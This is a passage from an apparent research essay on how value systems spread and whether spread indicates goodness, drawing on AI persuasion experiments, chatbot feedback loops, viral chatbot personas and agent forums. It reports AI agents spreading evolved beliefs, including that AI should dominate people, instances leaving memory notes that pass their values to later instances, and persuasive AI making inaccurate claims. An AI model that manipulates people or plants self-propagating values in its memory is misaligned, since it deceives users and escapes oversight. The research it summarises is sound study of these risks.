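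The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that memes are a poor model of culture, because people mostly reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. Someone who retells a joke remembers the point but seldom the exact words, and builds the rest from what they already know about jokes and people. Genes are copied almost unchanged, but much of the similarity between two people's versions of an idea may come from what their minds already had in common.

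Boyd and Richerson report an example from Pascal Boyer, who worked among the Fang people of Cameroon and Gabon. Fang children hear that ghosts want to harm the living. Nobody has to tell them that ghosts can see or have beliefs, because children everywhere assume this about anything with a mind. Californians who believe in angels assume the same about angels. If most of a belief comes from human nature, selection among memes explains only a small part of it.

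Boyd and Richerson accept much of this. They agree that ideas do not pass directly from one mind to another, and they reject the view of culture as a collection of gene-like memes that mutate blindly. But they deny that human nature can supply everything. Nobody is born knowing how to build a kayak, so people must learn the details from others. Gil-White (2008) also criticises the assumption that a Darwinian process needs replicators, units that are copied exactly, as genes are.

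Selection on transmission can work even when copying is quite inaccurate. Suppose 20% of the people who learn Ledger from talkative followers reconstruct it as a private matter, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Each talkative follower then leaves 1.2 talkative successors and 0.3 quiet ones. The number of talkative followers keeps growing, but their share of all followers settles at 40% instead of nearly 100%. If 40% made the mistake, each talkative follower would leave only 0.9 talkative successors, and the talkative version would die out. So selection works as long as a version's advantage in spreading outweighs people's mistakes in reconstructing it.

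Sperber's objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of births and conversions, which counts followers regardless of how they came to share a view. It also leaves the account of prestige and conformity mostly intact, because people can either copy or reconstruct what a successful person believes. It most weakens the claim that a value system's details must be there because they helped it spread, since some may be there because human minds tend to supply them.

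Reconstruction could make a strange value system less dangerous. Followers who explain Ledger from memory might gradually turn it into ordinary respect for ancestors. A written text would preserve the founder's words, though each reader would still have to interpret them. But followers' assumptions can also make a value system worse. If people readily assume that those who reject the truth must be wicked, a gentle doctrine may keep turning into a cruel one, however carefully its founder wrote it down.

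## Assessing value systems designed to persuade

A value system like Ledger can become good at spreading without anyone intending it, but people with advanced AI could also design one deliberately. In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman argues that people have explored only a tiny part of the space of possible ideas. Superintelligent AI could search the rest by introducing new ideas to simulated people and seeing which ones they adopt. He thinks it would be very surprising if people had already found ideas that spread almost as well as any idea could.

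### How much a search could gain

Most possible ideas have almost certainly never been tried, but how much more viral the best of them would be depends on how widely virality varies, which nobody knows. Suppose an average value system permanently converts 1% of the people who consider it, and that virality follows a bell curve on which each standard deviation triples the odds of conversion. The best of 10,000 random value systems would then convert about 41% of people, and the best of a billion about 89%. If each standard deviation only doubled the odds, the figures would be 13% and 41%, so even the best of a billion would probably not be viral in Neyman's strict sense.

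Religious founders borrowed from earlier successes rather than searching at random, and centuries of selection then improved on their work, so this historical search has probably done better than 10,000 random tries would. An AI system could also build on its best results, and much faster.

The search would work only if the simulated people behaved like real ones. To find ideas that people adopt permanently, it would have to simulate the next thirty years of a convert's life, with new friends, disappointments and rival ideas, which is much harder than simulating a conversation. If the simulation had flaws, the search might find ideas that exploit them but don't persuade real people.

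Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, ran a small search of this kind on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They wrote instructions that gave one agent a belief and the goal of spreading it, and another language model produced variations on those instructions. The researchers tested each version in a team of six agents assigned to write software, and kept the versions that spread the belief best. An agent counted as a convert only if the notes it left in its memory file clearly advocated the belief.

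The search produced harmless beliefs that spread fairly easily, such as a deep love of whales. The belief that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But the winning versions came from teams in which the first agent could message everyone, and they mostly failed to spread when that agent could message only one colleague.

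These results are weak evidence about people. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent may adopt a belief much as it would take on a new task. The experiment does show that even a simple search can find self-spreading ideas when ideas are easy to test, and that success in one setting may not carry over to another.

### How persuasive AI is now

The best evidence about people comes from experiments on political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, the conversation moved them about 9 points towards the model's position.

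The researchers also looked for ways to increase this effect. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points, though extrapolating that far beyond the data is unreliable.

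One of their methods resembles a small version of Neyman's search. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's mind most. This added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. A crude model of the listener was therefore enough to make AI modestly more persuasive.

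Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to explain its success, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

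*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The humans included the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment after practising with the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

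| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something neutral |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

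It also affected how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

One result looks close to Neyman's threshold for a viral value system. 48% of the participants who opposed a position beforehand supported it after talking to the AI. But they changed sides on only one policy, and the researchers asked them immediately after the conversation.

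Most of the effect later faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

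### What the experiments leave untested

Nobody in these studies tried to permanently change a person's basic values. People can change their minds about a policy without changing what they care about. If Ana learns that a tax falls mostly on the poor, she may stop supporting it because she still cares about them. Ledger would require her to stop caring about the poor except as material for an archive. A persuader who succeeds by piling up factual claims may have much less success at changing her values in this way, since hardly any fact bears on whether a complete record of the past is the only thing worth having. The persuader might do better arguing for the factual claims that often come with a value system, such as the claim that a lost god will return once the archive is complete.

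Each study also used a fixed set of positions, and the researchers varied only who argued for them and how. They measured how persuasive the advocate was, whereas Neyman is worried about a search for ideas that are themselves persuasive. A mediocre idea with a brilliant advocate may lose its hold when the advocate leaves. The researchers also did not check whether participants went on to persuade anyone else, which affects how far a value system spreads.

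Repeated conversations are another gap in the evidence. If each conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, about 26 conversations would move someone by 50 points, which a daily chatbot user would reach within a month. But later conversations may add little, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

The persuaders were all strangers to the participants. In the studies of conversion, friendship strongly affected who joined a new religion, so a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might be more persuasive than these results suggest. But the participants were paid volunteers, and most people may not sit through 15 minutes of political argument from a machine.

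These gaps will be hard to fill because an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an experiment that tried to change people's basic values permanently, and a proper test of permanence would take decades. The present results show that AI can already outdo skilled people at changing opinions for a short time, but not that any idea can capture most of the people who consider it. They also don't establish a limit on what much more capable AI could do.

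### Whether defences will keep up

Neyman expects defences to improve along with methods of persuasion and says he doesn't know which will improve more. In an encouraging early result, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. But they had not evolved those ideas to get past a warning, and someone who did might have more success.

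People may be harder to protect than agents. The 2026 persuasion study cites research in which telling readers that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. The study's own participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Better tools could make up for this weakness, but they would have to be very reliable if attacks were frequent. Suppose a filter stops 99% of traps, and each trap that gets through captures 60% of the people who consider it. A person's chance of capture is then 0.6% if they would have met one trap without the filter, and about 45% if they would have met a hundred. If AI makes traps easy to produce, the number of attempts could therefore matter as much as the quality of the filter.

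It also matters whether people can recover. A society can tolerate a filter that sometimes fails if the people it fails to protect can later change their minds. If capture is permanent, the number of captured people grows with each failure, and they may want to switch the filter off.

A group with far better AI than everyone else may be able to overwhelm their defences. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access for users would not remove this danger, because the companies that build the models could still decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. If many groups have equally good AI, more of them can defend themselves but also search for viral ideas.

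### Feedback between chatbots and users

AI could also entrench views that nobody set out to promote. Chatbots learn from what people write, and people in turn learn from them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this feedback loop can make a population confident in a false belief, because people mistake their own views, repeated back by a chatbot, for independent evidence.

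In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one chatbot are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. The chatbot gives each user's stated confidence a weight λ₁ when it updates its view, and each user gives the chatbot's confidence a weight λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means treating the other side's evidence as a tenth as strong as they claim. The result depends on

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, this equals 1. The chatbot takes on a tenth of each user's confidence, ten users' worth in total, and each user then takes back a tenth of that, or one user's worth. Confidence comes back at full strength even though nobody has learned anything new. If both weights are 0.2, it comes back four times as strong. When the value is above 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the new evidence and the group settles on a false answer; otherwise, the group eventually finds the truth.

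The threshold looks easy to cross, but the model leaves out things that would make it harder. People may give each person's opinion less weight as the group grows, and they can check facts elsewhere. The model also assumes that everyone keeps making their own measurements. Values may be more vulnerable than facts here, because nobody can measure whether Ledger is right.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents and an "authority", all run on a small language model. The agents held views on contested questions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority summarised the agents' views, and the agents read the summary and updated their own. On all four questions, the group ended up close to one extreme. But language models agreeing with one another are a poor substitute for a human population,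 and the researchers say the simulations are much simpler than real life.

For evidence about real users, they analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model, as we would expect if feedback were reducing variety. When the researchers followed each of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A drop in the variety of what people type to a chatbot also doesn't show that their values can't change.

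### Chatbot personas that users pass on

In 2025, some users came to believe that they had "awakened" a conscious being in their chatbot. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes their behavior, based on a search through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many of these users began posting on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character with its own name and style. They shared "seeds", prompts that draw a similar persona out of someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that preserve a particular persona. Some also promoted a loose quasi-religion called Spiralism, and some said they were posting so that future models would learn from the posts during training.

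Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and she suspects that an update in late March was responsible. When she tried a few of the seeds on a later model, about half produced the right kind of persona.

This partly resembles a memetic trap, because the persona encourages its user to do things that create more personas, and the user's old interests become less visible, at least online. Lopez calls most cases parasitic because the personas reinforce users' false beliefs, though she thinks many do no overall harm and says she isn't sure what she has found. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, explores what the comparison to parasites would predict, while acknowledging that it is imperfect.

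A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offered the simpler explanation that people who believe a persona is conscious and in danger may spread it out of kindness, as they might help a refugee. They would be acting on values they already had, like Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of someone with good values and a false belief about digital minds. If so, convincing them that the persona feels nothing might be enough to make them stop.

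Lopez's method can't show how viral the personas are. She looked for people who were already posting about them, so she couldn't count those who met a persona and lost interest. Given how many people use ChatGPT, even thousands of cases could mean a very low rate of adoption. She also noticed that the users often had an interest in mysticism, a history of mental illness or heavy drug use, so the risk may be much higher for some people than for most. The cases were only months old when she described them, so they can't show whether the effect is permanent.

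### Values that pass from one AI to another

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and posts about "Crustafarianism", a faith with crustaceans as its symbols, soon appeared there. Some observers thought that the agents had founded a religion by themselves. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the site, found several groups of posts with a shared religious vocabulary, including "eternal prompt" and "amen". It also found that nearly a third of the posts it could sort by topic were boilerplate.

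People seem to have been behind much of the excitement. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much. Agents on Moltbook normally woke on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest fell in between. None of the six widely noticed phenomena that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

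Timing is only indirect evidence of whether an agent acted autonomously, since an owner can schedule regular posts and a technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly. It is also better evidence of who started Crustafarianism than of why other agents joined. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after receiving upvotes and drifted from their stated personas. So agents on the site did influence one another, but Crustafarianism is poor evidence that they can convert one another to a new value system without human help.

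Value systems could also spread less conspicuously, through AI systems' memories. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers an AI system that runs as many separate instances and keeps notes that later instances read. An instance that wants to influence the long-term future has a reason to leave notes that make later instances share its values, while an instance without such aims does not. Values that motivate their own spread are therefore more likely to reach later instances. If each instance with such values passed them on to two others, one instance would lead to more than a thousand after ten rounds. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

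Papadopoulos and colleagues later tested something similar, though they planted the ideas themselves. Agents met in pairs and lost all memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only if an agent wrote it into its files and passed it on at the next meeting. Some ideas lasted ten meetings in a row, but their content often changed. Agents blended an idea with their existing instructions to be helpful, and they retold it in their own words, usually making it milder. Ideas changed less when agents copied the text exactly.

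The changed versions spread just as well as the originals. Someone who judges such an idea by its founding text could therefore be judging a version that no longer circulates. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights, and later agents passed on only a promise to treat the next agent as real.

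## Weighing spread as evidence of goodness

In *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, Neyman treats a value system's success in winning over many of the people who consider it as weak evidence that it is good. He probably expects more viral value systems to be better on average, but not by enough to make most viral ones really good. He adds that the relationship may reverse among the most viral ones.

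He doesn't explain the possible reversal, but his definition of "viral" suggests a reason. A viral value system has to keep its adopters as well as win them, and a good one may encourage people to go on questioning it. Suppose an open-minded value system wins 80% of the people who consider it, but 40% of those later leave. It permanently keeps 48% of the people who consider it, so it isn't viral. A closed-minded rival that wins only 60% but keeps them all is viral. Anyone who looked only at the most viral value systems would tend to miss the open-minded ones, unless people who question them usually decide to stay.

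### The burden of explanation

Neyman thinks anyone who expects almost no viral value systems to be bad needs to explain why. If virality and goodness were unrelated, viral value systems would be bad as often as any others, which could be very often if only a narrow range of values is good.

People adopt views partly because they judge them to be right, so we shouldn't start by assuming that a value system's virality is unrelated to its goodness, as we would for the number of letters in its name. Someone who expects no connection has to explain why those judgements are no evidence of goodness. Someone who expects a close connection also has to explain how people recognise good values when they have so little to check them against. The presumption against a value system should be stronger if an AI system found it by searching for whatever converts people, since such a search would use flaws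 in human thinking as readily as good reasons.

Neyman's only evidence is that the most viral ideas in history have, in his view, an "okay but not great" record. He doesn't list them or say how he scored them. His thresholds count a value system as neither good nor bad if it is worth, say, 10% or 30% of what perfect reflection would reach. A history full of such value systems would show that popular values can waste much of what people could have achieved, but not that traps are common. Since no known movement seems to have been viral in the strict sense, history is also poor evidence about the extreme cases that worry him most.

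### Why good values might spread better

The simplest reason to expect good ideas to spread is that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. An honest advocate of a true claim can draw on everything people know, while an advocate of a false one has to hide some of it or make things up. Neyman partly accepts this argument, so he expects that the best ideas will probably be viral. This makes his problem harder, because people who protect themselves by avoiding every compelling idea would probably miss the best ones too.

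The argument applies most clearly to the factual side of moral disputes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Better evidence could resolve their disagreement. It could also expose mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. But two people may agree on all the facts and still want different things, and then neither has evidence that the other lacks.

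Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people are hard to fool, which is a more general reason for optimism. If listeners usually lost by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening long ago. Mercier and Sperber therefore think people evolved to check what they hear by comparing it with what they already believe, judging whether the speaker is competent and honest, and weighing the arguments. They also think people are much better at judging other people's arguments than at finding faults in their own. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students solved a well-known logic puzzle alone, but 75% of small groups solved it after talking it over.

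The nine in ten guests who turned down the Unification Church after a weekend workshop fit this picture. But people can recognise the answer to a puzzle once someone explains it, and a dispute about final values may have no such answer. Checking new claims against existing beliefs also protects whatever people already believe. A slave owner who compared an abolitionist's speech with what his neighbours had taught him would probably have rejected it. And people have most reason to be careful about claims that might harm them, which a value system that benefits its followers at the expense of foreigners or animals does not give them.

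In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch distinguishes two ways for an idea to last. Rational memes, in his terms, survive because people criticise them and still find them useful or true. Anti-rational memes survive because they disable their holders' ability to criticise them, for instance by making doubt feel shameful. He expects rational memes to do well in a society where people criticise everything, while anti-rational ones can last for centuries in a society that punishes criticism.

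If Deutsch is right, popularity should count for more where people can criticise a view safely. Ten thousand followers in a country with a free press and no penalty for leaving are better evidence than a million in a country that imprisons critics. However, many value systems survive partly by withstanding criticism and partly by suppressing it. Ledger's followers might argue openly about how to preserve paper but treat any doubt about the archives as a disgrace. A practice may also survive a long and free debate if the people or animals it harms can't take part.

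Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, described good altruistic decision-making as a deep basin of attraction, like a valley in which a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push. The practice could correct itself, because people who want to help others effectively have a reason to look for mistakes that make them less effective. It could also spread, because they have a reason to teach their methods so that more people do good.

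This is an attractive account of how a good value system could spread without trickery, but self-correction improves people's values only if they are willing to question their goals as well as their methods. Ledger's followers also want to do good as they understand it. They could test which scanners work best, admit every failure and teach recruits to do the same, and they would only get better at filling the world with archives.

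Good values could also become common without persuading anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about future generations have more reason to save, and might choose to have more children. If they invest their savings well, their share of the world's wealth will grow. Suppose patient people hold 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would own half of all wealth after about 160 years. But people with very different goals could be just as patient, such as a dynasty that wants to own as many galaxies as possible. The most important decisions may also come before slow growth has had much effect.

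### Traditions that seem to work

People also tend to keep traditions that help them get what they want. Societies all over the world have developed marriage, lullabies and ways of settling disputes, probably because people everywhere want partners, sleeping babies and an end to feuds. If this is how most culture develops, a widespread value system has at least seemed useful to many people.

To spread, a tradition only has to seem useful. People can easily see whether a spear kills a deer, but they took a long time to recognise the benefits of washing their hands. Rain magic spread widely because rain eventually falls, and because people will try almost anything when a harvest is at stake. Shamans, who enter trances or other unusual states to deal with spirits, appear in nearly all the societies that anthropologists have compared. Governments and churches have often tried to suppress shamanism,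 but it usually comes back. Its persistence is good evidence that people want some control over illness and bad weather, but it isn't good evidence that shamans provide that control.

A belief can also be useful to some people and harmful to others. Stories about witches can give people an explanation for their misfortunes and an excuse to attack a rival, so those who tell them may gain while the accused suffer. But if people kept only what served their own goals, it would be hard to explain why some societies gave up cruel punishments or extended rights to people who had no power to demand them. Empathy, reflection and institutions such as courts may have counteracted self-interest. That would make moral progress possible, but it would also mean that some of the best values spread despite being inconvenient to the people who adopted them.

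A defender of the self-interest explanation can reply that these changes often benefited the people who made them. A ruler who ends torture may win popular support, and free workers may produce more than enslaved ones. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases in which adopting a more generous value left people clearly and lastingly worse off. Britain's campaign against the slave trade in the 19th century is a plausible case, since Britain spent a great deal of money on it and many sailors died.

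### What moral progress shows

The decline of slavery, the growth of democracy and better treatment of women seem to show that good values prevail in the long run. If they prevailed because people became wiser, a value's spread would be fairly good evidence that it is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that attitudes on these issues have improved over the past few hundred years, but think this is only a weak reason to expect people to converge on the right values.

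One reason to doubt that spread indicates goodness is that modern people learned most of their values from modern society, so they would approve of its values whichever way history had gone. An observer in 1700 who treated spread as evidence of goodness would have found slavery on almost every continent and concluded that it was probably acceptable.

If people who have lived with two value systems nearly always move from one to the other, their choice seems more informative than the opinion of someone who has known only one. But a trap would also produce one-way movement. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships before becoming a clergyman and later campaigned against the slave trade. His testimony is valuable mainly because he described what happened on the ships, which other people could check.

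Moral change also has several possible explanations that don't involve wisdom. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may owe their success to a single wave of change that could have gone another way. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Alternatively, industrial economies may favour liberal societies, in which case the trend might end once AI does most of the work and human labour loses its economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values because this made trade easier and war less likely.

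Outside pressure has changed what people say they believe, and sometimes what they do believe. Many countries gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain. The Mormon Church taught polygamy for much of the 19th century, but in 1890, after pressure from the US federal government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. Many people would call these changes improvements, but they do not show that better values win arguments, because a stronger power with worse values could have used the same methods.

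The record also looks less impressive if we include changes for the worse. By 2025 more than 70 billion land animals a year were dying in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. The United States imprisons far more people than it once did. Total utilitarians, who want to maximize the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, may also regret the fall in family size. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that the US would have over a billion people today if women there had kept having at least four children each. People with different values will score these changes differently, which is part of what makes the record hard to judge. People also tend to hear less about moral decline than about moral progress, because pointing out decline often means defending views that have become unpopular.

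Even real progress may have relied on mistreated groups pushing for change themselves. Enslaved people, women and workers protested, went on strike and argued for their own rights. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this, and designers could make digital minds that never complain, even if their work is bad for them. So the success of past movements is weaker evidence about how people will treat such beings than about how they will treat groups that can speak for themselves.

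### Are the world's values converging?

The argument from moral progress also assumes that liberal values are spreading across the world. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries surveyed more than once. For each of 40 questions, they calculated each country's average answer and measured how far apart the averages were.

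By 2022, countries had moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The differences grew most on "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. Countries' views on whether homosexuality is justifiable became 141% more spread out, and their views on euthanasia 61%. When the survey first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest surveys, the figure had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

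Countries' values can also grow further apart while changing in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, cites an analysis by the political scientist Christian Welzel in which emancipative values rose in almost every country he studied, fastest in the most advanced economies. Welzel estimated some of the earlier figures because many countries joined the survey late. So liberal values may have become more common in nearly every country even though countries disagree about them more than before.

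Jackson and Medvedev found that most of the divergence came from rich Western countries pulling away from the rest, and that it slowed over time. Countries with similar wealth tended to have similar values, and so, increasingly, did countries in the same region. These patterns are hard to explain if good arguments for emancipative values won people over wherever they heard them, since Western films, books and websites reached most of the world in this period. But governments may have kept people from hearing or discussing the arguments, and a few decades may be too short for a fair test.

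Welzel also found that a country's wealth and its emancipative values reinforce each other. This supports the idea that liberal values spread because they suit a modern economy. Prosperity is good for people, so a value system that produces it has something in its favour, but the system could still be wrong about animals or future generations.

The survey is limited as evidence about the whole of morality. Its 40 questions leave out many values, and its samples sometimes miss groups such as indigenous peoples. It also measures each country's average views, so it can't show how many individuals considered a new value and rejected it.

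### True and false news

Researchers can measure the spread of facts more easily than the spread of values, because fact-checkers can establish which claims are true. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 Twitter retweet chains from 2006 to 2017, involving some three million people. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the stories true, false or mixed, and agreed with one another at least 95% of the time.

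False stories spread further and faster on Twitter than true ones. They were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after controlling for differences between the accounts that posted them, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so popularity does not explain the difference. Automated accounts do not explain it either, because they sped up true and false stories about equally.

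Vosoughi and colleagues worried that fact-checkers might choose unusual stories, so they had three students check another 13,240 chains that the fact-checkers had not covered. The results were nearly identical. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found a similar pattern on Weibo, a Chinese platform, where false news passed through longer chains of users than true news did.

*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, by Juul and Ugander (2021), corrected part of this account. Large chains of retweets tend to differ in shape from small ones, and false stories produced more of the large ones. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the differences in shape disappeared. They concluded that both kinds probably spread in similar ways, and that false news is simply more infectious.

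Small differences in infectiousness can have large effects. If each share leads to an average of *r* further shares, and *r* is below 1, a chain that starts with one post averages 1/(1 − *r*) posts in total. When *r* is 0.5, the average is two posts. If *r* is 70% higher for a false story, at 0.85, the average is nearly seven. So a false story could reach more than three times as many people even if each reader were only moderately more inclined to pass it on.

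Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty may explain the difference. False stories were less similar to what users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust. Anyone inventing a story can make it as surprising as they like, while a reporter is limited to what happened. Novelty could also help values spread. A rule such as "keep your promises" is familiar, so people have little reason to repeat it, whereas a claim that everyone has been living wrongly gives them something to talk about.

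But people sometimes share a story without believing it, because it is funny or because they want to warn others about it. In the growth formula given earlier, sharing affects how many people each adherent gets to consider a value system, not what fraction of them adopt it. The Twitter study shows that popularity on a social network is a poor guide to truth, but it gives no reason to think that false claims convert a larger fraction of the people who see them.

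### Moral outrage

Moral language can also affect what people share. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word expressing both a moral judgement and an emotion was associated with about 20% more retweets.

Later work made the finding less certain. In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn tested it on other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also showed that the same kind of analysis could find an apparent effect even for the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a new replication and a combined analysis of the available studies, which found a smaller but positive average effect.

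If the effect is real, it gives angry versions of a value system an advantage over calm ones, whether or not the anger is justified. An abolitionist and a witch-hunter can both write with moral fury. The effect also concerns how people word a message, so it isn't evidence about whether readers changed their values.

### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring adoption because they ask people what they believe before and after hearing an argument. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with AI could reduce belief in these theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) looked at why this works. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single message. It fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people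 without facts or arguments. Building rapport and telling stories seemed to matter much less.

This is encouraging for anyone who thinks that truth has an advantage, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also tested whether AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories. In one experiment, the researchers told the AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory using only accurate information. Arguing against the theory reduced belief by 11 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 4.6 points. In earlier experiments without the accuracy rule, arguing for a theory raised belief about three times as much, which would make it at least as effective as arguing against one.

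Some of the gap under the accuracy rule arose because the AI refused to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations but hardly ever refused to argue against it. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the AI cooperated, or would have cooperated if asked, the gap shrank to about 3 points.

So listeners responded to evidence but did not reliably distinguish real evidence from invented evidence. Truth had an advantage mainly when the persuader had to be honest. Outside a laboratory, people can look things up and hear from the other side, which may give truth more of an advantage than it had in these conversations, but they may also hear only from people who already agree with them.

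These theories make claims about what happened, which evidence can support or refute, so the results are most relevant to the factual claims that come with many value systems. When people disagree only about whether archives are worth more than happiness, both sides may have their facts right, and a rule against lying would not help either side much.

### Do moral arguments change what people do?

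Good reasons can help good values spread only if people respond to those reasons. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this in an experiment published in 2020, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read about and discussed the ethics of eating meat, while others did the same for giving to charity. The researchers then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. Before the lessons, 52% of larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

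Opinions changed as well. In the meat group, 43% of students agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. The researchers repeated the test with other classes and found a similar fall in meat purchases. This time, students who had also watched a film of factory farms were no more likely to call eating such meat unethical than those who had only read and discussed an argument.

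These are better measures than a questionnaire alone, because the students paid for their own lunches and probably weren't thinking about the experiment. The change is modest, though, and receipts from one term can't show how long it lasts. Many of the students may already have cared about animals and only learned how farms treat them, in which case their basic values didn't change.

The experiment also tested arguments for only one conclusion. If Singer is right about factory farming, the experiment shows that a good argument changed people's behaviour. But a persuasive essay in defence of meat might have increased meat purchases just as much. To find out whether people respond more to good moral arguments than to bad ones, researchers would have to present equally skilful arguments on both sides of questions whose answers are already known. Few moral questions have answers that everyone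 accepts, and almost nobody is open to persuasion on those few.

### Debunking

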